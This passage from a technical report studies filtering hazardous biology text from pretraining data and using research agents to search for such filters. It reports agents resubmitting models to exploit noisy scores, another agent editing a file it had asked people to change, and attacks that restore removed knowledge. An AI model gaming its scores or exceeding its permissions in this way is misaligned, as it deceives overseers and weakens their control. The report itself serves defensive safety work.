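| Filter that removes 90% of hazardous text and some harmless science | 63% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 0.10% | 3.17 | 2.51 |

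The best topic weights make the corpus mostly computing text. Computing has the least hazardous material, and in a plain average of the losses, the improvement on computing offsets a rise of nearly 8% on biology. More than a third of the hazardous text remains. Even dropping biology and chemistry would leave a quarter of it, in the general and computing pages. The filter removes far more hazardous text and barely changes the retain loss, because it can distinguish between documents within biology.

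The calculation is easy if the regression has the form that worked best in the Olmix tests, which predicts each loss as c + exp(a·w), where w is the vector of mixture weights and c and a are fitted from the proxies. Maximising one such loss is the same as maximising a·w, and the retain constraint defines a convex region, so a standard solver finds the exact answer. Maximising the average loss over several forget-domain tests removes this guarantee, and the solver may stop at a local optimum. Olmix ran its optimiser in reverse once, to find a deliberately bad mixture for an experiment.

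### Why topic weights suit hazardous text badly

A mixture optimiser divides a budget among large blocks of text, or domains, whereas a safety filter must pick out a small amount of text from across all of them. Smaller domains help a little. Liu and colleagues tried treating 100 websites as separate domains, but even a single website can hold a few hazardous pages among thousands of harmless ones.

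Training less on a subject may not make a model worse at it. DoReMi cut two collections of biomedical papers and abstracts from 19.2% of the mixture to 1.6%, yet the large model's loss fell on every domain, including those two. Xie and colleagues suggest that some domains need few examples and benefit from better learning on other domains. PubMed Central, the collection with the biggest cut, still supplied about 480 million training tokens. A developer who reduces the weight of biology data to keep a model ignorant of biology could instead get a model that learns biology more efficiently.

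DoReMi's rule is also backwards for this purpose. If the reference model has learned some virology and the proxy has not, the excess loss on virology is high, so DoReMi raises virology's weight, which would tend to undo the effect of a filter.

The best weight for clearly hazardous text is zero, or as close to zero as the filter can get, and the optimisers handle weights near zero badly. DoReMi mixes a small uniform amount into its weights at every step, so with 22 domains none can fall below about 0.0045%. In a training run as long as Beam's, that share would be about a billion tokens. Olmix penalises distance from the original proportions, and the slope of that penalty becomes infinite as a weight approaches zero, so its solutions keep every domain at a positive weight.

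RegMix allows a weight of zero, but its data provide little information about amounts just above zero. If a hazardous domain holds 1% of all tokens and Liu and colleagues' sampling rule uses a middling setting, about 467 of 512 mixtures would contain less than 0.01% hazardous text, 23 would contain more than 1%, and only 22 would fall in between. A filter that misses 2% of the hazardous text leaves a corpus that is 0.02% hazardous text, which is in that sparsely sampled middle range.

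The predicted loss at or near zero weight then depends on the form of the regression. BiMix, an earlier method whose formula the Olmix team tested, predicts a loss from negative powers of the weights, so the predicted loss becomes infinite at zero. A regression built from decision trees, which Liu and colleagues preferred, predicts the same loss for every weight below its lowest cut-off. The form c + exp(a·w) predicts about the same change in loss when a weight falls from 0.02% to zero as when it falls from 1.02% to 1%. Shilov and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. In their experiments with bilingual stories, a filter that missed only 1% of the Spanish gave a noticeably worse balance of forgetting and retention than a perfect one.

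Another problem is that forget loss has no natural maximum. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.8, and a model that was confidently wrong would have a higher one. Held-out loss on ordinary text improves towards a limit, but a program that maximises forget loss can keep raising it by damaging the model's general grasp of language, until the retain constraint stops it. The result therefore depends mostly on the constraint, and somebody has to choose its tolerance.

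The choice can be expensive. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, as in the earlier illustration, offsetting a 2% rise in retain loss takes about 22% more compute. For a model the size of Beam, which costs about $4 million at the earlier rate, that adds nearly $900,000.

Studies of unlearning have found that the tolerance can also change which method looks best. *RULE* (2025) compares methods at several minimum levels of retained quality, and two of them score zero once the minimum reaches 0.6. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026), one method leaked less of the forgotten material than another in one test (38% against 47%), but its perplexity on retained text was 79, against 3.3 for the other. The paper caps that perplexity at 10 and calls the cap a practical guardrail, without claiming that 10 is the right number.

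Floor effects also leave the regression little variation to fit. The proxy models that work for capabilities have between 1 million and 30 million parameters, which makes them smaller than any model Rathi and Radford trained. At that size, the effect of filtering may be too small to distinguish from differences between random seeds.

### Changing what the optimiser searches over

The most useful fix is to put hazardous text in its own domains. A classifier scores every document, and the developer divides the suspicious ones into bands, for example scores of 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5 and above 0.5. Each band becomes a domain whose weight can fall to zero but cannot rise above its natural share. The top band hardly needs an optimiser, since its best weight is expected to be zero. The right weights for the middle bands are less clear, because these bands contain most of the harmless biology text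 that a strict filter would discard.

Olmix showed that when part of a corpus changes, the developer can keep the relative weights of the unaffected domains fixed and treat them as a single domain in the new search. Over five successive changes, this reuse kept 95% of the benefit of starting afresh with 74% fewer proxies. It worked less well when the fixed and changing domains affected the same tests, as ordinary and hazardous biology clearly do. A sensible search would therefore have five domains: three bands, ordinary biology, and everything else. By the rule above, it needs 18 proxies. At 521 million parameters, a size at which Rathi and Radford could compare filters by loss, these would take about 400 H100-hours, or $700. The rule comes from capability tests, so a weaker signal may need more proxies.

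The search can also set filtering thresholds directly. The developer fixes the topic proportions, and the optimiser searches over the share of each topic to remove, for example between 0% and 50%. Unlike the best weight for a hazardous domain, the best removal rate usually lies inside the search range, so a regression has data on both sides of it. This approach also allows a strict threshold for general web pages, where false positives remove little useful text, and a looser one for biology. The threshold sweep by Rathi and Radford was a one-variable version of this search.

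A third option is to keep the mixture fixed and change how much the model learns from each part of it. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives each domain its own weight in the training loss. For a simplified two-domain model, it proves that the best weights reach a pair of losses that no change of mixture with a shared learning rate can match or beat on both domains. A loss weight of zero is the loss masking that Rathi and Radford applied to medical tokens, so such an optimiser could also cover token filtering. However, the theory is about lowering both losses, and nobody seems to have extended it to raising one.

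Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible way around the unreliable region near zero in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*. They train one "expert" model per domain and combine the experts' predictions in proportion to a candidate mixture, which gives a good estimate of the loss of a model trained on that mixture. When the hazardous data has zero weight, its expert drops out, so the program can calculate the forget loss there instead of extrapolating. However, separate experts cannot show what a single model would infer about virology from ordinary biology, an effect that appeared only in the larger protein models.

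The optimiser should aim for a target forget loss rather than maximise it. The developer could train one proxy with an extremely broad filter, treat its forget loss as the level of an ignorant model, and solve for the mixture with the lowest retain loss that reaches, say, 90% of the rise to that level. Retain loss should have separate limits for biology, chemistry and other neighbouring subjects. These limits need no extra proxies and would have ruled out the computing-heavy corpus in the example. Olmix also found that fitting one regression per test predicts better than fitting a single regression to the average.

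The Olmix experiments support applying all these limits only when solving for the final mixture, and letting the proxy models train on mixtures that break them. Olmix tested this with a limit on repeating scarce data. When the proxies were confined to permitted mixtures, they covered too little of the range, and the final model was worse. For safety, this means training some small models on more hazardous text than any developer would accept in a final model. The risk is minor at these sizes, but it is probably a reason to keep the proxies private.

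Developers don't need to fix a tolerance before the search. Once the proxies exist, solving for tolerances of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% takes seconds, and the results form a trade-off curve (a Pareto front) on which no mixture beats another on both forgetting and retention. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) does something similar when it mixes datasets for training reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. It varies the weight on each goal and recovers much of the trade-off curve. A developer could train larger models at three or four points on a curve like this, then choose a tolerance based on the forgetting and retention measured at each point.

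### Published attempts

As of October 2026, no arXiv paper appears to use a mixture optimiser on pretraining data with a safety objective. A developer may have tried it privately or described it somewhere less formal. The survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues mentions safety only to note that a poor mixture might complicate it later.

The closest published work concerns fine-tuning. *SEAL* (2024) learns a weight for each example in a fine-tuning set, so that a model fine-tuned on the weighted data has the lowest possible loss on a separate set of safe examples. It has the same nested structure as mixture optimisation, and its objective is bounded because it minimises a loss on good answers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a similar formulation to choose safety examples for repairing a model after fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) removes examples instead of weighting them. From a set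 of 939,343, it removes the 20% of examples whose gradients most resemble those of unsafe answers. All three methods work on individual examples, which is practical only because fine-tuning sets are small.

Researchers who vary the share of safety data usually set it by hand. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compares fine-tuning sets with 0%, 15% and 100% safety examples and does not use an optimiser.

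Mixture optimisers look better suited to toxic text than to weapons knowledge. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 4chan posts were a separate source whose best share was well above zero, and the toxicity score could not go below 0. A search over three sources, such as ordinary web text, 4chan posts and text rewritten as refusals, would need 12 proxy models by the Olmix rule. Pretraining them would cost about as much as Li and colleagues' twelve runs, at most $4,000, and post-training would add to that. The $4,000 is nearly a hundred times the estimated cost of the 75 Olmix proxies. It is also unclear whether toxicity after post-training varies smoothly enough with the mixture for 12 proxies to suffice.

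## What research agents have achieved in data research

A mixture optimiser can only adjust the weights its designers gave it, whereas a research agent can write a new program for choosing data, train a small model on the result, and use the score to write a better program. Several teams published experiments with this loop in 2026. They all aimed to make models more capable, but a search for a safety filter would use the same loop, so the agents' successes and mistakes are a reasonable guide to how well they would search for one. The fixed software that runs around the agent, training the models and returning the scores, is called a harness.

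### A ten-minute test and a very small gain

*AutoData* has the fastest research loop. Meng and colleagues used an agent to search for the best way to choose 2.6% of ClimbMix, a corpus of 553 million documents that Nvidia had already selected for quality. The agent wrote programs that chose documents using a table of their properties, such as length, repetitiveness, topic, format, and how well a small language model predicted the text, without reading the documents themselves. For each program, the harness trained four 125-million-parameter models, identical except for their random seeds, and returned their average score. One training run took about ten minutes on an H100.

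GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote 400 programs, half to lower the loss on held-out text and half to raise CORE, an average score on 22 standard tasks. Based on the reported run times, the 1,200 programs needed about 800 H100-hours, or $1,400 at the earlier rate. The team then took the best program from each search and trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the documents that program chose. The table compares these models with ones trained on a random selection from the same corpus. Loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better.

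| Parameters | Loss, random selection | Loss, program found by loss search | Loss, program found by CORE search | CORE, random selection | CORE, program found by CORE search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 | 0.104 | 0.114 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 | 0.205 | 0.201 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 | 0.236 | 0.239 |
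| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 | 0.261 | 0.273 |

The program from the loss search beat random selection by 0.1% at the size where the agent found it, and by less at the next two sizes. At 897 million parameters it was slightly worse than random. Meng and colleagues' claim to the lowest loss at every size from 125 million to 897 million parameters is true only if you take the better of the two programs at each size. At 1.3 billion parameters, both programs had higher loss than random selection, though the gap is within the variation between random-selection runs. The CORE gains look larger, but none is statistically significant, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

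The ranking of the two programs by loss also reversed as the models grew. The program from the loss search was 0.6% better at 125 million parameters, and the other was 0.2% better at 897 million. The gaps are small, but this is a clear case where testing on a small model put two selection rules in the wrong order.

The gain was probably small because Nvidia had already removed most of the bad text. Two standard quality filters gave higher loss than random selection at every size. The agents' best programs, by contrast, chose part of their data at random, a third of the documents in the loss search and half in the CORE search. Gemini's best program in the loss search chose 85% at random.

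Some of the reported improvements could be luck. In one test, GPT-5.5 worked with different subsets of the document properties, and the best program it found for each subset beat random selection by about two standard deviations. If scores varied as much between programs as they did for random selection, the best of 30 useless programs would be expected to do as well.

A search for a safety filter would have a much larger effect to detect. A corpus that Nvidia has cleaned for quality still contains virology papers, and removing a subject changes the loss on that subject by far more than 0.1%. The harness would need few changes to run such a search. It would need a hazard score for each document in the table of properties, and it would have to report the loss on forget-domain text.

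### Agents tend to tune one idea

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could run the whole data curation loop. The agents had ten attempts to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000. After each attempt, the harness fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on the chosen examples and returned its scores on eight tests. The agents could not change the training recipe or the evaluation code, and an automatic check rejected any dataset that overlapped with the test questions.

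The model averaged 28.8 before fine-tuning and 37.1 after fine-tuning on all 665,000 examples. With 10,000 random examples, it averaged 31.9. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached 33.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, reached 33.3. Two published selection methods scored 33.3 and 33.2 with the same number of examples. The agents also ran experiments reliably, with fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashing for reasons other than outside incidents.

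An agent's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of ten attempts, measured on the same tests whose results the agent received as feedback. The best of ten random selections, a fairer comparison, scored 32.5, and Claude Code still beat it by 1.2 points.

The agents were much better at running experiments than at choosing which ones to run. One Claude Code session began by balancing the sources in the pool, then spent most of its remaining attempts adjusting their shares. The score rose from 33.1 to 33.7. Kang and colleagues had a language model label every attempt, then varied the instructions to see whether the agent would explore more. The table shows the results for Claude Code, with three sessions for each set of instructions. A "shallow" attempt is a small adjustment with a weak rationale.

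| Instructions | Attempts that tried a new kind of rule | Shallow attempts | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 27% | 47% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Plus a list of possible strategies | 43% | 46% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Plus summaries of research papers | 38% | 37% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Must cite evidence for every change | 34% | 9% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must adapt a published method every time | 67% | 0% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

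Optional advice changed what the agent wrote in its notes more than what it did. Having to cite evidence made its reasoning look better but its results worse. Only the requirement to adapt a published method raised the best score. In the best session, the agent chose examples on which the model had a high loss, then dropped those with the highest loss because they were likely to be garbled. This beat both published methods even when those had 100,000 examples. But the average over the three sessions was only 0.3 points higher than with no extra instructions, so most of the evidence for this requirement comes from that one session.

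This habit would probably hurt a safety search more, because the largest published gains in safety filtering came from changing the kind of filter. An agent that started from EleutherAI's pipeline would probably work mostly on the blocklist and the threshold, and might never try filtering tokens. A developer could require it to try each published kind of filter before tuning any, since there are only a few. Using several different language models as agents might also help. In AutoData's loss search, GPT-5.5 used the same type of selection rule in 91% of its programs, while Gemini and Opus both used a different type in 87.5% of theirs.

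Kang and colleagues also ran a smaller pretraining experiment, in which Claude Code filtered a collection of captioned images for training a model that matches pictures to text. The trained model averaged 0.166 on 38 tasks, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 with no filtering. This gain is far larger than AutoData's, probably because the image collection was much less clean before filtering. An ordinary web corpus that still contains hazardous text is more like the image collection than like ClimbMix in that respect.

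### Slow runs and a faulty grader

With larger models, an agent gets only a few attempts, so it takes longer to correct a mistaken belief. In Hugging Face's 2026 project VLM Data Autoresearch, Claude Opus 5 had a budget of 11,000 H100-hours to find the best training mixture for a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Each run took about 38 hours on eight H100s and cost roughly $530 at the earlier rate. The agent finished 19 runs on different mixtures, and seven other runs failed.

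The agent's best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The baseline was the strongest mixture that Hugging Face's researchers had found after using more than 200,000 H100-hours on comparisons and experiments. This is the most impressive result in this group of studies because the agent improved on months of expert work with about a twentieth of the compute, although it started from the data pool those researchers had built.

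The agent also spent about three days trying to fix low scores that were caused by a bug in the grading code. Its models were doing badly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and many of the answers marked wrong began with the correct letter. The agent suspected that the models were losing points by adding explanations, so it ran experiments that trained them on shorter answers towards the end of training. After more confusing results, it read the grading code. The grader accepted a bare letter, or a letter followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected the answer if there was a blank line between the two. The fifth experiment had scored 4.6 points below the baseline on ScienceQA, but after Hugging Face fixed the grader, it scored 1.6 points above.

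The same fault would be more dangerous in a search for a safety filter, because a grader that rejects correct answers makes a useless filter look good. In a search for a more capable model, it makes a good mixture look bad, and somebody eventually investigates. An agent trying to lower a model's score on WMDP-Bio has no obvious reason to investigate when the score falls. The harness should therefore also test each filtered model on harmless questions in the same format, where a sudden fall would reveal the fault.

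Hugging Face deliberately did not tell the agent how to combine the benchmarks into one score, so the agent wrote its own formula and revised it several times. Of the 19 runs, run 11 scored highest under the final formula, but run 5 scored highest under Hugging Face's plain average. The agent had a sensible reason for the revisions. It had noticed that a model's ScienceQA score varied between successive checkpoints about five times as much as the limited number of questions could explain, so it began averaging the last few checkpoints. This takes little extra compute and reduces noise in any proxy experiment. But a researcher who can change the formula after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours a preferred run, so a safety harness should fix the formula in advance.

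One of the agent's findings is mildly encouraging for filtering. A model trained on 3 million examples, repeated 3.7 times, scored 3.6% above the baseline on the agent's measure, while a model trained on more than 8 million different examples from the same sources scored 4.9% above it. If repetition lowers the score this little, a developer can remove a lot of text and repeat some of the rest. However, the language part of this model was already pretrained, so the result may not apply to pretraining from scratch.

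### Searching without training

An agent can test many more filters if the loop includes no training. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *MetaCurate* for fine-tuning data made up of records of coding agents trying to fix software bugs. A language model judged which record in a pair would be the more useful training example, and the team kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed. An agent then wrote filters that gave each record a score. The harness measured each filter by its concordance, the share of judged pairs that the filter ranked in the same order as the judge, with ties counting as half.

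The search tested 45 filters. A comparison method that trained a model to test each filter tested only three and cost 3.5 times as much (about $659), so judging a filter was about 50 times cheaper than training a model to test it. The team used the final filter to choose 1,000 of 4,286 records and fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on them. The model fixed 64.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, compared with 61.7% after fine-tuning on random records and 62.7% with the training-based method. On a second pool of records, the filter beat random selection by 3.6 points.

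These leads are about the size of the noise or a little larger. Each figure is an average over three evaluations of a single trained model, so the reported margins don't include variation between training runs.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether concordance predicts the result of training, which matters more for a safety filter. They fine-tuned models on data chosen by four successive versions of the filter. Concordance for the four versions was 0.845, 0.851, 0.856 and 0.912, and the models fixed 62.4%, 62.0%, 63.3% and 64.0% of bugs. Four points with this much noise are weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues call the support preliminary.

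A developer could adapt the method by asking a judge which of two documents would teach a model more about making a pathogen. This is probably easier than deciding whether a single document is hazardous, and the answers would allow the developer to rank borderline documents, which yes-or-no labels cannot do. However, concordance has the same weakness as the F1 scores that misled Anthropic's CBRN team, because it measures agreement with a language model's judgments and not the effect on a trained model.

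Cost is another obstacle to applying the filter. Kim and colleagues' filter calls a language model to score each record, at about $0.004 a call. At that price, scoring EleutherAI's 410 million documents would cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $27,000 for the training run. Web pages would cost less to score because they are shorter than coding records, but the developer would still have to train a small classifier to imitate the filter.

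### Agents in safety research

The best evidence that agents can find safety methods comes from post-training. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents working on ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents tried 1,601 methods. The best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score. For all ten problems, they also helped on a test that the agents had never seen, and they helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea, although the researchers could not revise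 their ideas after seeing results. The agents changed finished models rather than filtering pretraining data, and they could try about 150 methods per problem because the results came back within the hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that alignment research may slow down where failures only appear in long runs.

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have used an agent to search for a pretraining filter with a safety objective. A company may well have run such a search privately, since developers rarely describe their filters, as EleutherAI has complained.

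### What a safety-filtering harness would need

The harnesses in the data studies return a capability score, which an agent can try to raise. A safety search needs two scores and a limit on retain loss, as in the constrained problem for mixture optimisers. Shilov and colleagues compare methods by their forget loss at the same retain loss, and a harness could do this for every candidate. The agent would submit a rule that scores documents, and the harness would choose the threshold. The harness could train proxies at three thresholds, draw a line through the results, and report the forget loss at the permitted retain loss. This would triple the compute for each candidate, but an agent could no longer improve its score just by removing more text.

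The limit on lost capability also needs a strict test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its score on a capability test lay entirely below the untreated model's. The tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. The winning method lowered scores for following precise instructions on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. A filtering harness should accept a filter only if the whole confidence interval for its retain loss is within the tolerance. This is practical because loss gives much narrower intervals than scores on a few hundred questions.

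A filter meant to cover several hazards should have a separate forget score for each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined their safety tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. With a plain average, an agent could score well by removing one family of viruses thoroughly and ignoring another, and the filters for protein models were uneven in roughly that way.

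Some tests have to stay hidden from the agent. Hugging Face's agent could read the benchmark questions and made good use of them. It found that 84% of the questions in a supposed test of visual perception were about recognising people, places, artworks or text, and it changed the training mixture accordingly. But an agent that could read WMDP-Bio would soon write a filter fitted to its 1,273 questions. In the Anthropic project, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden test, and their instructions never mentioned it. Using a hidden test to choose among the finalists biases the winner's score on it upwards, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept a further audit that they didn't use to make any choices.

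Hidden tests do not stop an agent from exploiting luck. The team found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. In a noisy proxy experiment, resubmitting would often work. The harness should refuse duplicate submissions and retrain the leading filters with new random seeds before it reports a winner.

A person should also read the winning filter. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents cannot reliably locate reward hacks, so review by a second agent is not enough. Reading the filter should not take long, since AutoData's best programs are about 20 lines each, and a reader who knows the field would notice a rule that drops exam papers. The same paper reports that people are still pivotal in designing benchmarks, especially at the ideas stage. Starting the Anthropic agents from a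 human researcher's idea made no measurable difference, but those agents were searching for methods that scored well on tests people had chosen. For a safety filter, people should probably write the tests and leave the search to agents.

The agent must not be able to change the code that scores its work. Hugging Face froze the training and scoring files, and the loop stopped if any of them changed. But the team left the program that generates new training examples unfrozen. After asking three times for a person to change that file, the agent checked its permissions and noted in its logbook that "It was ours the whole time." It then added the feature it wanted, along with nine tests. The change was harmless, but it suggests that an agent will treat any file it can edit as its own. In a filtering harness, the frozen files should include the labelled test documents, the forget and retain sets,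 the training recipe and the procedure for setting thresholds. The agent should still be able to read the grading code, because Hugging Face's agent found the fault by reading it.

Access to hazardous documents is the only thing that research on safety filtering needs and capability research does not. AutoData's design, in which the agent uses only a table of properties, would remove most of the risk, but it would also make the agent much less useful, because improving a filter requires reading its mistakes. The agent could safely read the harmless pages that a filter wrongly removes, but it most needs to see the hazardous pages that the filter misses, and a list of those would be useful to someone making a weapon. A separate model could read the missed pages inside the harness and report only general descriptions, such as "lecture notes that use abbreviations missing from the blocklist".

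A developer could also let an agent work out the filtering method on medical text, with full access to it, and then have a small team of cleared staff run the finished pipeline on the real subject, such as weapons. The agent could lose some of its advantage, since a medical blocklist would not help with weapons, but the training recipe, the type of classifier and the way to set thresholds should carry over.

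The agent should have no internet connection while it can see hazardous text, and this probably wouldn't hurt its performance much. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on the problem of flattery, removing parts of the harness one at a time. The agents did about as well without internet access. Without a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop suggests that earlier research may help, so a developer could copy the relevant papers into the agent's workspace before disconnecting it.

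## Checking a filter before it is used

A search selects a filter using small models and a few fixed scores, so that filter still has to pass checks the search left out. The table lists these checks in the order a developer should run them. Costs assume a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the size EleutherAI trained, and a price of $1.75 per H100-hour.

| | Check | What the developer needs | Extra cost | When to run it |
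|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read removed and kept documents | The filter's decisions | About seven hours of reading and up to $4,000 of model calls per finalist | During the search with a language model as reader, then by hand for the finalists |
| 2 | Measure neighbouring subjects | The search's own proxy models | Almost none | For every candidate |
| 3 | Run tests the search never saw | A filtered and an unfiltered full-size model | About $55,000 to train both | Once, after the search |
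| 4 | Put hazardous facts in the prompt | The same two models | Almost none | Once |
| 5 | Train further on harmless data | The same two models | About $15 per run, plus the developer's own post-training | Once, and again if the post-training changes |
| 6 | Try to restore the removed knowledge | The finished model | About $15 of compute per attempt | Last, after a smaller version on the finalists' proxies |

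Reading documents and measuring neighbouring subjects are the only checks that are easy to run during the search. The last three take very little compute themselves, but their results are meaningful only with a model that knows enough, which usually means the full-size one.

### Reading what the filter removed and kept

In a small audit of its filter, EleutherAI published, for each of six sources in its midtraining data, two randomly chosen documents that the filter with the classifier had removed. They include an encyclopedia entry about a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a news story about oil prices. Most of the rest are ordinary medicine and biology, and none of the twelve would obviously help anyone make a weapon. If a fifth of all removed documents were hazardous, a random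 sample of 12 would have a 93% chance of including at least one. The true share is therefore probably lower, although two documents per source is not a random sample of all removed documents.

The benchmark scores did not show this waste. EleutherAI inferred from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores that the filter had caught enough hazardous text. EleutherAI did not measure the filter's errors on the real corpus, because labelling that much text is difficult.

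The audit also suggested causes of mistaken removals that an agent could fix. Removing non-technical pages about COVID-19 was a common mistake, and most of the pages removed from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, were probably harmless. EleutherAI suspects that the classifier, which was trained only on English text, misclassified translation exercises. A person could read 400 randomly chosen removed documents in about seven hours, at a minute each, and estimate the hazardous share to within five percentage points.

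Kept documents are harder to audit because so few of them are hazardous that someone reading a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. It is better to have an independent model find candidates for review. *No Safe Dose*, the 2026 study of image generators, took 7.85 million images that one safety classifier had passed as safe and scored them with three other classifiers. At least two of the three flagged 1.0% of the images as unsafe, and all three flagged only 0.1%.

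For text, a developer could have a strong language model score a million documents chosen at random from those the filter kept. At the $0.004 a call that Kim and colleagues paid, this would cost about $4,000. If one kept document in 10,000 were hazardous, the sample would contain about 100, and staff cleared to read such material could check whatever the model flagged. The scoring model should not be the one that labelled the filter's training examples, since it would probably repeat its own mistakes. A separate sample should cover documents that the blocklist flagged but the classifier let through, because a missed protocol is most likely to be among them.

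### Subjects next to the removed one

A filter usually harms the subjects closest to the one it removes the most, and an average over all subjects can hide this. Besides measuring loss on biology papers, Rathi and Radford tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions in biology and other subjects that the medical filter was meant to spare. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and did not change scores on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

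EleutherAI also scored high-school and college biology separately from general knowledge, which it measured on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. It left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. This keeps knowledge the filter is meant to remove out of the scores, but harmless virology is probably the subject that this filter damages most, and EleutherAI did not measure it as something to preserve. A developer whose customers include vaccine researchers would need to measure it. High-school and college biology also have only a few hundred questions between them, so a drop of three or four points could be noise.

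During the search, the separate loss limits suggested earlier for neighbouring subjects can serve as this check with almost no extra compute. The document audit can help choose the subjects. Judging by EleutherAI's twelve documents, immunology, antibiotics and public writing about epidemics seem like good choices. The developer should repeat the check on the full-size model by asking it questions about the same subjects.

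### Tests the search never saw

Keeping a test secret does not help much if its questions come from the same documents as the filter's labels, as with EleutherAI's filter and WMDP-Bio. The WMDP release does not include the source paper for each question, so EleutherAI could not separate the test's source papers from the filter's labeled documents. A low WMDP-Bio score after filtering is good evidence that the filter removes the text behind those questions, but weaker evidence that it removes other text on the subject.

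EleutherAI was more careful with its labelled documents, keeping each paper and all its rewritten versions on the same side of the split between training and test data. A search harness should do the same, or an agent could score well by recognising papers it has already seen in another form.

The hidden tests should also cover topics that the search did not use. WMDP-Bio has six topics, including reverse genetics and viral vectors, so a harness could use four to score filters during the search and keep the other two for the hidden tests. A filter that had learned only the vocabulary of the first four would do noticeably worse on the other two. This test is most useful for blocklists, because an agent can easily fit them to a set of terms.

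The hidden set should include questions that the model answers in its own words, as well as the shortcut-resistant questions described earlier. In one of EleutherAI's attacks, small changes to the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but the same kind of attack failed when the models were not given the answer options. EleutherAI suspects that the attack relied on general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A person should also read the grading code first, because a faulty grader can make a useless filter look good.

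As with toxic text, the classifier that judges output in the final check should be one that the search has not used. *No Safe Dose* used four classifiers, and their estimates of unsafe output from the model trained on the cleanest data ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But all four gave that model the lowest rate and gave higher rates to models trained on more unsafe images. A ranking that several classifiers share is therefore probably reliable, although the absolute rate from any one of them is not. If a new classifier reverses the order of two filters, the search has probably overfitted to the old classifier.

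The developer can run part of this check before training a full-size model, by measuring the finalists' proxies on hazardous text from sources that the search never used, but the question tests have to wait for the full-size model. If the winning filter fails, the developer can try the runner-up, but using the reason for the failure to guide the search would turn the hidden test into another training signal. Writing a second hidden test in advance is therefore worthwhile.

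### Hazardous facts supplied in the prompt

A filter affects what a model remembers, so a user who supplies the missing passage can get around it. EleutherAI tested this with its 1,000 questions written by Claude, each meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract it came from. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking, a post-training method, resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection across EleutherAI's attacks, but no combination of safeguards worked when the team both trained the model further on hazardous text and supplied the abstract.

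This check helps the developer decide what other protection a model needs, especially if the model can search the web. It is of little use for choosing between filters, since even a perfect filter would fail it. EleutherAI argues that a model with a search tool adds little risk because a person could run the same search. That argument is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a technical paper that the person could find but not understand. For a product with web search, the developer should test with real search results as well as hand-picked abstracts. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a removed skill from just a few examples in the prompt.

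Filtering can still help here, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to work through the subject in its written reasoning. Rathi and Radford point out that this gives monitoring software much more to detect than a short answer from memory would. EleutherAI suggests that a company that keeps its weights private can also use the weakness deliberately, by giving trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and everyone else only the filtered model.

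### Harmless training afterwards

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, and the evidence on whether this undoes the effect of a filter is mixed. When EleutherAI trained its filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise.

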